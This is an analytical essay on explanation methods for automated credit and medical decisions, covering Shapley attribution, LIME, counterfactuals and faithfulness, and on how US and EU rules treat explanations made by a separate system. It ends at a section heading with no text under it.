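# Should Regulators Demand Auditable Explanations Generated Separately from the Deciding Model?

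## How explanations come to be made by a separate system

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or very nearly decide, what happens to people. A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. An imaging model marks a scan as suspicious, and the patient has further tests. Many of these models have no structure a person could read. A neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees produces a number, but no single part of the model corresponds to a reason. Yet the law in several places entitles the person affected to reasons.

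Firms often meet the demand for explanations with a second system. The *deciding model* produces the score that decides the case. An *explainer*, which may be a formula, a simpler stand-in model or a language model, then produces an account of that score. This account is called a *separate explanation* because the explainer had no part in the decision. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether regulators should demand separate explanations that an outsider can check. Some would require them from any system that can supply them. Others would require a deciding model simple enough to read, and still others would regulate test results or the grounds for using the model at all. Much of the disagreement is about how the decision and its explanation are produced.

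### One refused application

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, described a procedure for explaining the bank's credit refusals and tried it on a simulated credit card applicant. Her file holds ten items of the kind a credit bureau supplies. She has no past-due accounts, but her credit history is shorter than average and lenders have checked her file three times in the past year.

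An explanation can diverge from the decision as early as the data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a complete credit pipeline on 32,581 public loan records, of which 9.56 per cent lacked an interest rate. Their software filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar records. Even if an explainer accurately describes how the model used that estimate, the applicant is reading about an interest rate that nobody recorded.

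The deciding model then produces a score. The network that Nair and colleagues trained gives their applicant a default probability of 0.294. The risk at this step is explaining the wrong model. Pratama and Tseng's score comes from five models whose outputs a sixth combines, so they explained the whole combination, because reasons drawn from one component would describe a model that doesn't make the decision.

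Nair and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.25 for their illustration, so the applicant is refused. At 0.30 she would have got her card. The cut-off is as much a cause of the refusal as anything in her file, but an explanation of the score leaves it out. Nair and colleagues also caution that a human guided by the model often makes the final decision. If a loan officer weighed something else, explaining the score no longer explains the refusal.

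The explainer then compares the applicant with a *reference profile*, a real or constructed applicant whom the lender would accept, and divides the difference in score among the inputs. Each input gets a signed number, its *attribution*. Nair and colleagues built their reference profile from the 75th percentile of each input, which gives a default probability of 0.016. They measured the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, and found it to be 3.24. The length of her credit history accounts for 1.93 of that, recent credit checks for 1.17, balances for 0.13, and the rest for almost nothing.

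The applicant missed the cut-off by just 0.22 in log-odds. The other 3.02 is the distance between the cut-off and a very safe borrower, so the attribution mostly describes how she differs from an excellent customer rather than why she failed. The procedure allows other reference profiles, including the nearest point at which she would have passed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a refusal letter should use a profile close to the cut-off.

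The choice of comparison group matters a good deal, even among applicants who barely passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explained simulated refusals twice, first against a broad sample of applicants just inside the cut-off, then against those in that band whom the model handled most like the person refused. The leading reason changed for 32 per cent of those refused. In the starkest case, which they chose for that reason, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit, mainly cards. Against the broad sample, late payment contributed 1.87 to her refusal and revolving credit slightly less than zero. Against the similar group, with her file and the model unchanged, late payment fell to 0.61 and revolving credit rose to 1.14, because everyone in that group had also paid late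 but used, on average, only 27 per cent of their limits.

The lender then has to turn the numbers into a reason code, a standard phrase that states a ground for the decision. It groups related inputs and keeps only the few with the largest contributions. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) gives "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report" as one of the phrases that US rules suggest. This step removes the sizes of the contributions and can also remove some of the content. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from "revolving credit" does not settle whether the letter should name a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

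The last step is the letter, which in the United States is called an *adverse action notice* and must state the *principal reasons* for the refusal. Some proposals have a language model write it. In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the text presented three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

Lenders used statistical scores long before they used explainers. A traditional scorecard sorts each characteristic into bands, gives every band a number of points and adds the points up. The reasons are already there. Take the applicant's points away from those of a comparison applicant, line by line, and the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. In a linear model the contribution of input *k* is simply its coefficient times the difference between the two applicants:

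$$E_k = b_k\,(x_k^{\text{refused}} - x_k^{\text{reference}})$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. With such a model, someone still has to choose the comparison applicant and decide how many shortfalls to report, but nobody has to estimate how the model calculated its total.

The drawback of a scorecard is its rigidity. Sudjianto and Burakov note that it attaches the same value to 85 per cent utilisation in a fifteen-year credit file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Newer models let the effect of one input depend on the others, so the reasons for a decision can no longer be read directly from the model.

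Suppose a model has two yes-or-no factors, high debt and short credit history. Its log-odds are measured from a reference profile that has neither factor and scores 0. High debt alone scores 1, and short history alone scores 2. An additive scorecard would have to give an applicant with both a 3, but this model gives 5. The extra 2 comes from the combination, and nothing in the model assigns it to either factor. Any method that reports one number per factor therefore has to choose how to divide it.

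### Dividing the score: Shapley values

The commonest rule for the division comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share the winnings of a team among its members, and Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, applies his formula to the inputs of a model:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of factors, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out factor *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the reference profile's. The bracket measures how much the score changes when factor *i* switches to the applicant's value after the factors in *S* have switched. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before factor *i*. The result is the average change in the score caused by switching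 factor *i* when the factors are switched one at a time, in every possible order.

With two factors there are only two orders, each with weight one half.

- Debt: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 2) = 2
- History: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 1) = 3

The numbers add up to 5, as they should. Each factor keeps its own effect and takes half of the joint one.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per input, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions: the numbers sum to the score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. The proof takes as given *v*, the model's score when only some inputs are present, so it does not determine how to fill in the absent ones. Nair and colleagues fill them in from one reference profile, while SHAP averages over the values they might plausibly take.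 Both methods follow the formula, but they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

Because Shapley's rule divides a joint effect equally, a refusal letter can omit the factors whose correction would help the applicant most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payment adds 3 and credit checks add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule gives the first two factors 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payment and credit checks. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would not be prompted to check it.

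### Fitting a simpler model nearby: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the deciding model on each, and fits a simple model *g* to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

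Here *f* is the deciding model, *z* is an altered copy of the original case *x*, *D* is the distance between them, and Ω is a penalty that keeps *g* short enough to read. In the full version, *g* can use a simplified form of the input, such as whether a word is present. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. The user sets the width σ, which determines what counts as close.

The two-factor model shows how much the explanation depends on that setting. Fitting a straight-line *g* to its four combinations with equal weights gives debt 2 and history 3, the same as before. Halving the weight for every factor that differs from the applicant's changes these values to 2.3 and 3.3, and cutting it to a tenth each time changes them to 2.8 and 3.8. As that fraction approaches zero, the values approach 3 and 4, which is what the applicant would gain by losing one factor while keeping the other.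 Lundberg and Lee identified the weighting that makes such a fit return Shapley values in general, and LIME uses a different one.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the deciding model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no accurate linear explanation. They suggest measuring how poorly the explanation fits the model and showing the result to the user. Nair and colleagues add that, for refusals, an explanation fitted around the refused applicant can fail when the accepted profile is far from the applicant's.

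### The smallest change that flips the decision

A *counterfactual* divides nothing up. It states what would have had to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement they look for a changed profile *x′* that reaches the desired score *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real one:

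$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second large changes to the inputs. In practice, they keep raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. They recommend calculating *d* by dividing the size of each input's change by that input's typical spread and adding up the results. This tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

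With a cut-off of 3 in the two-factor model, the applicant would pass if she had either lower debt or a longer history. She would score 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Both counterfactuals are true, and the choice between them depends on how one compares a pound of debt with a month of history. History has the larger Shapley value, but a counterfactual letter could properly mention only debt.

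Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure can change a counterfactual. Using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades, they looked for the smallest change that would bring each student to an average prediction. For a student with a previous grade average of 3.1 and an entrance test score of 39, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. The measure they recommend kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the test score to 34. For another student, plain squared distance gave a grade average of minus 1.6, which shows that a counterfactual can be true of the model even when no real student could match it.

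### What "separate" can mean

All these explainers are separate from the deciding model in that they are different algorithms, but a lender can run both, as Wells Fargo's researchers proposed. The lender then chooses the reference profile, the settings and the rule for selecting reasons, and it also has to defend its own decision in the letter.

The lender can also buy an explanation tool. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports that the US credit rules helped create a market for tools designed to satisfy them, and Shanklin and colleagues list products from H2O.ai and Fiddler among the tools that firms have proposed for writing adverse action notices. A bought tool introduces a second company's choices, but it isn't independent in the sense an auditor would want, because the lender still supplies the model and the records and is the tool company's customer.

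An auditor outside the firm can also run the explainer, using an attribution method or a counterfactual search on the deciding model and comparing the result with the explanation the applicant received. This is the only arrangement in which the maker of the explanation has no stake in the decision. It works only if the auditor can access the version of the model that made the decision and repeat the lender's own calculation. To make the calculation repeatable, the lender has to have kept an *explanation specification*, which records the method and its version, the reference profile, the settings and the rule for choosing what to report.

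An explainer's access to the deciding model varies independently of ownership. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, and so does the Shapley calculation that Nair and colleagues use. For *K* inputs, their calculation runs the deciding model 2 to the power of *K* times, so their ten inputs take 1,024 runs, or 32 when grouped into five. An outsider who can submit test applications could do the same. Other explainers use the model's internals. Lundberg and Lee describe one version of SHAP that works from the coefficients of a linear model and another that passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network. Choosing a reference profile can also need internal access. Sudjianto and Burakov found their "similar" applicants by checking which branches of the decision trees each one shared with the person refused.

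A characteristic weakness of explainers that use only a model's inputs and outputs is that they sometimes test it on impossible records. To isolate one input, they score mixtures of two people's data, which can combine one applicant's card balance and limit with another's utilisation. The deciding model will return a number for such a record, even though its training data contained nothing like it. Nair and colleagues, and later Sudjianto and Burakov, reduce the problem by switching related fields together. Using the model's internals doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either, since the version of SHAP for neural networks is fast because it approximates.

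### Faithful, plausible, justified

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the deciding model did in the case at hand, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart because people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. A *justification* gives reasons why a decision is good and, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes, need not describe how anyone or anything reached that decision. An account can be faithful, plausible or a justification without being either of the other two.

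Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a source of plausible but unfaithful explanations is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. A generator trained on old refusal letters might well give "insufficient income" as the reason for refusing Nair and colleagues' applicant. That is an ordinary reason, but income is not among the model's ten inputs, and if she earns plenty, it is no ground for refusing her either. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a legal decision depends on it, as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending.

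In Sudjianto and Burakov's stark case, the applicant had held credit for 294 months, more than 24 years. When she was compared with the broad sample, the age of her file still counted towards refusal, by 0.40. The explainer reported this correctly, because the model had learned that younger files carried less risk among heavy users of credit, a pattern the researchers had built into their simulated world. A letter listing "length of credit history" against her would therefore be faithful to the model, but almost any reader would take it for a mistake, and it would not show that refusing her was acceptable.

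A decision can be justified without being explained. Suppose the lender replies that a known and unacceptable share of past applicants with scores like hers defaulted, and that independent tests have confirmed the model's error rate. That may be a good defence of the refusal, but it leaves out what in her file produced the score, and it is unlikely to convince her as an answer to why she was turned down. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" in this sense, to mean the case for using a model on a whole population, and treats the ability to contest a single decision as a separate matter. Others apply the word to the single decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) contrasts an explanation of how a decision came about with the reasons that make it acceptable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, draws a similar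 line for credit scoring between a system's internal logic and reasons grounded in legal and social norms. Górski also gives a clear example of the difference, an attribution showing that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. If the figure is accurate, the applicant can use it as evidence of discrimination.

An explanation can be more or less faithful to the model it describes. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a critic who looks hard enough can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking whether a method is faithful or not is unproductive, and that researchers should measure how faithful it is for particular models and kinds of cases.

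## What credit, data-protection and medical device rules require

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give accurate reasons, and it either meets that duty or breaks it, whereas researchers can treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids discrimination in lending and entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account or worsens its terms. Regulation B sets out the duty in detail, and an official commentary interprets the regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been responsible for both since 2011. European data-protection law gives people a wider right to an explanation but sets a vaguer standard for it. The rules on medical devices mostly cover what a clinician needs to use a device safely.

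### What a US lender must tell the applicant

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it can give its reasons then or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, the lender must state the principal reasons specifically. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score isn't enough.

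The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the commentary on these notices, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor even when the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. A text generator that gave "insufficient income" as the reason for a refusal by a model with no income input would plainly break these requirements.

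The commentary is much less strict about how much a notice must explain. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This makes an odd reason easy to hide. The applicant whom Sudjianto and Burakov simulated had a 24-year credit file. If the file's age had been a principal reason for refusing her, the lender could lawfully have written "length of credit history", and she might have concluded that 24 years was too short.

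The commentary also doesn't set how many reasons a lender must give, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It gives no threshold for "principal". This matters when factors have joint effects, because a lender using Shapley's rule can leave out of its letter the factors whose correction would help most, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues. That lender has applied a respectable method consistently, but it is hard to tell whether it has left out a principal reason, because the commentary assumes that each factor has its own score.

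The commentary also specifies which reasons a lender must give when a decision has more than one stage. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes it and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model considered the same items. An accurate attribution of the score would be the wrong explanation to send in that case. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and an officer refuses after further review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. Where one item, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that item.

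A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when someone uses a consumer report, typically a credit bureau's file, to make an adverse decision. It covers landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders. Anyone who used a credit score must disclose it and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four, in order of their effect. Under the commentary, listing these factors does not satisfy a lender's separate duty to explain a refusal. The bureau's score may be only one input to the lender's own model, in which case explaining the score accurately does not explain the lender's decision.

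### Two approved ways of choosing the reasons

The commentary does not prescribe a method for picking the principal reasons, but it gives two examples. Both compare the points that the applicant scored on each factor with an average for other people, and both report the factors with the largest shortfall:

$$d_k=\bar{s}_k-s_k$$

Here *s* is the applicant's score on factor *k*, and *s̄* is the comparison group's average score on that factor. The comparison group is applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark in one method, and all applicants in the other. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

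The choice can reverse the reasons. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 90 and an applicant scores 75:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 42 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Card utilisation | 20 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 75 | 91 | 16 | 110 | 35 |

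Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's main problem is a short credit history, and the payment record hardly matters. Compared with all applicants, the payment record matters most and credit history least. A letter based on either comparison would be lawful and accurate about the scorecard. The first would explain how the applicant missed the cut-off, and the second would explain how the applicant differs from customers in general.

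With a scorecard, at least, anyone who has the points table and the averages can repeat the calculation. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no "score on factor *k*" to subtract. The lender has to construct one with an attribution method, and in doing so it makes most of the choices that determine the answer. It is also unclear what "substantially similar" could mean for such a model, since the calculation that the lender's results should resemble itself requires an attribution method.

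Even though Sudjianto and Burakov drew both of their comparison groups from applicants who barely passed the cut-off, the leading reason still often depended on which group they used. A lender could defend either group under the commentary.

The CFPB acknowledged the problem in *Innovation spotlight*, a post now in its archive. The agency noted that the two example methods date from 1982 and that their application to current AI models and explainability methods might be uncertain. It wanted to explore how accurate explainability methods are, particularly for deep learning and for models that combine several others. It was otherwise encouraging, and said that not having to explain how a factor affected a decision gave lenders with complicated models useful flexibility. The CFPB later added a warning at the top that the post gave an incomplete description of the law, and that lenders may not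 use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons.

### The circulars on complex models

That warning summarised the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which concluded that a lender still owes specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and it can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

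The agency based this partly on the purpose of the notices. Congress expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit standing and to be able to correct a lender that had acted on wrong information. Applicants can't do either if the reason they are given is plausible but had nothing to do with the refusal.

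The CFPB addressed separate explanations in an endnote. Lenders may rely on post-hoc methods, which explain an output after the model has produced it, but the CFPB called these approximations and said "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It warned that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

The endnote rightly puts the burden on the lender that chose the model, but it does not say what validation would involve. It specifies no test or tolerable error rate and gives no role to anyone outside the firm. "Approximation" also describes some explainers better than others. LIME approximates the deciding model, whereas the procedure of Nair and colleagues runs the model itself, so its arithmetic can be exact for a given reference profile. Whether that profile yields the principal reasons remains doubtful, and a lender could pass a test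 of numerical accuracy without addressing that question.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the last step, putting a result into words. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, and some lenders had been choosing only from that list. The CFPB explained that checking the closest reason does not comply if that reason is inaccurate. The lender must change the form or write in the true reason.

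Its examples show how specific the agency expected reasons to be. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that the profession matters only because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. The CFPB argued that because lenders need not explain how a factor bears on credit, naming the factor precisely may matter even more when the connection is not intuitive.

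This reasoning matters for how inputs are grouped. A group label such as "revolving credit" may be the most accurate summary of what the explainer measured but still be too vague for the applicant who receives it.

### The withdrawal, and the duty that remains

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents. The agency gave general reasons in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It also had less need of guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement to what statutes require, and it saw no reliance on the old documents that would justify keeping them. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but during the review the agency would not prioritise action against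 firms that departed from the withdrawn texts.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that publishes manuals for consumer lawyers, advised its readers not to make too much of this. NCLC (2025) pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations had not changed, and that a court can still find a withdrawn circular's reasoning persuasive. It also said that the CFPB had not criticised any specific interpretation. That is slightly too strong, because the notice does criticise one opinion, on fees for account information. But it does not criticise either circular on adverse action notices, and NCLC's main point holds. The circulars never had the force of law, and Circular 2023-03 states that such documents impose no legal requirements on outside parties.

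A lender must still give specific reasons that describe the factors actually scored, and it may not omit a principal factor. But the CFPB's express statement that a lender using a post-hoc method must be able to validate it is no longer in effect. Arguably, the duty is still implied, since a lender that cannot test its explainer has no good grounds for believing its notices are accurate. A lender's lawyer could now reply that no federal credit rule requires such a test, and the CFPB has given firms little reason to expect it to insist on one.

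The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April 2026 that took effect 90 days later, changes the provisions on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and lenders' self-testing. It does not change section 1002.9, which covers notices. Under the revised commentary, a lender that rejects someone as ineligible for a special programme must still notify them as section 1002.9 requires, and the CFPB stated that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements.

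The rule does change what an applicant can do with a true reason. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral factor could be unlawful discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification. The CFPB now holds that the Act contains no such test, and that a neutral factor is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people because of a protected characteristic. An attribution can show that a factor counted, and perhaps that it counted more heavily for one group, but it can't show intention. An equally accurate letter is therefore now weaker evidence of a breach.

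The revised commentary also requires a lender that wants to use age in a scoring system to revalidate the system often enough to keep it statistically sound, for instance by checking how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments. This tests whether the score predicts repayment. The commentary on notices does not require lenders to test whether the reasons they give describe the score, or to record which method they used to choose those reasons.

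The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the April rule on 29 October 2026, with NCLC among their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their complaint is about the protections that the rule removed or narrowed. The rule did not change the notice section, so the duty to give reasons should stand whoever wins.

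According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a further rule of 1 May 2026 removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Regulators and researchers could have used those data to look for signs of bad explanations, such as one lender giving nearly every applicant the same reason. Small-business applicants will have to rely on the individual notices the law entitles them to.

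PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November on a Federal Reserve warning that an applicant's rent and job history, which some lenders consider, can act as a proxy for unfair lending. If a lender refuses credit because of such data, the applicant's rights depend partly on how the lender got it. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. States can add their own duties, and Colorado's SB 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027.

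### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to know what others do with their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. This applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. That wording once left a gap, because a credit agency could argue that it had only supplied a score, while the lender that made the decision knew little about how the agency had calculated it.

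In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency, which would explain its method only in outline and cited trade secrecy for the rest. Under the ruling, the duty to explain can fall on the company that runs the deciding model, even when another company sends the refusal. The holding does not cover a bank that gives the score little weight among many other factors, and whether reliance is "strong" is a question of fact in each case.

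*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

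The phrase "actually applied" is the closest the GDPR cases come to requiring faithful explanations. The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual, which a separate explainer could supply. But a model usually has many true counterfactuals, and under the judgment the company can choose among them as long as the information it gives is meaningful.

Its procedure for trade secrets is more concrete. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law may not generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The procedure gives an outsider a chance to compare the explanation with the model, but only after a dispute has begun and only if the authority or court has the expertise to use what it receives.

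The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not fully automated. Human intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the outcome. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and these rights. The employee who has to explain and reconsider the case will probably depend on an explainer's output, and the directive sets no test for that output.

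Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers credit scoring, which settles most of the disagreement among commentators about whether the article adds anything for people refused credit. It gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them if a *deployer*, meaning the organisation that uses the system, based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of that annex lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting fraud. Article 86 excludes only point 2 of the annex, on critical infrastructure.

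The doubt arises from the third paragraph of Article 86, which says the article applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Article 18 of the credit directive will usually provide it for an ordinary consumer loan, and the GDPR will for a fully automated refusal. Article 86 then applies to cases that neither law covers. A likely example is a mortgage refusal by a bank employee who considered a score but didn't rely on it strongly, because the credit directive doesn't cover home mortgages.

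The applicant would also get different information under Article 86, which requires clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A lender might comply by listing the three things an employee considered, including the score, while saying very little about how the model produced the score.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Chapter III's classification rules and duties for high-risk systems. The proposed delay did not directly cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, but that article depends on Chapter III's definition of high-risk systems.

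### Medical devices

Software that explains its recommendations well can be exempt from US medical device regulation. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with the kind of medical information that professionals ordinarily use. It must support or provide recommendations rather than replace the professional's judgement. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

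An imaging model that flags a scan fails the condition on images, so no explanation can exempt it. For other software, the review condition gives developers an incentive to explain its recommendations. In its guidance on decision-support software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the test, has recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose and inputs, the logic behind its recommendations, and the data and studies that support them. The agency reissued that guidance in January 2026.

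This test is more about whether a recommendation is justified than whether the explanation is faithful to how the program reached it. Suppose a program recommends a drug and displays the patient's kidney function next to the relevant clinical guideline. A doctor can check that the guideline supports the drug for this patient, and can reach the same conclusion without the program. The program itself might have relied on something else, such as a correlation with the patient's postcode. The test protects the patient as long as the doctor actually checks, and evidence on how clinicians use explanations is relevant to how often that happens.

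For machine-learning software that does count as a device, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published non-binding guiding principles on transparency in June 2024. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The regulators would like users to know how a device reaches its output, but they accept that this information isn't available for some devices, and they give at least as much weight to how well the device performs and for whom.

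The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and to supply instructions for using it. For riskier devices, a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state, checks the evidence before sale. The regulation doesn't give patients or doctors a right to reasons for a particular result.

The AI Act adds requirements for devices containing AI that need a notified body's assessment, which it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires a design that lets users interpret the output and use it appropriately, and instructions that cover any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available".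 An attribution map laid over a scan would be such a tool. The Act does not require the map to be faithful, though a misleading one would make correct interpretation harder.

These devices are high-risk because of the product legislation that covers them, and most are not listed in Annex III. A patient whose scan a model has flagged therefore usually has no claim under Article 86. Systems that triage emergency patients are an exception, because Annex III lists them.

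### Who explains and who checks

None of these binding rules sets a test that an explanation made by a separate system must pass. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools. Circular 2022-03 addressed the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, but it was never binding and the CFPB has withdrawn it. The other rules specify what the recipient must receive and let the organisation choose how to produce the explanation.

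| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | Must the reasons be true of the model? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Yes: only factors actually scored, with no principal reason left out | Federal and state enforcers, and courts if someone sues |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Anyone using a credit score in an adverse decision, to the person affected | Yes, of the credit score: key factors in order of effect | Federal and state enforcers, and courts |
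| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company making the automated decision, including some credit agencies, to the person affected | Largely: the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Data-protection authorities and courts, which can demand trade secrets |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender to consumer, on request | No express test; must cover the logic of the processing | National authorities and courts |
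| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to person affected, on request | No express test; must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements | National authorities |
| US decision-support test | Developer to health professional | No: the professional must be able to review the basis of the recommendation | Developer at first, then the FDA |
| EU device rules and AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Manufacturer to hospital or clinician | No test for single explanations; users must be able to interpret the output | Notified bodies and national authorities |

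## The case for requiring explanations from any system that can supply them

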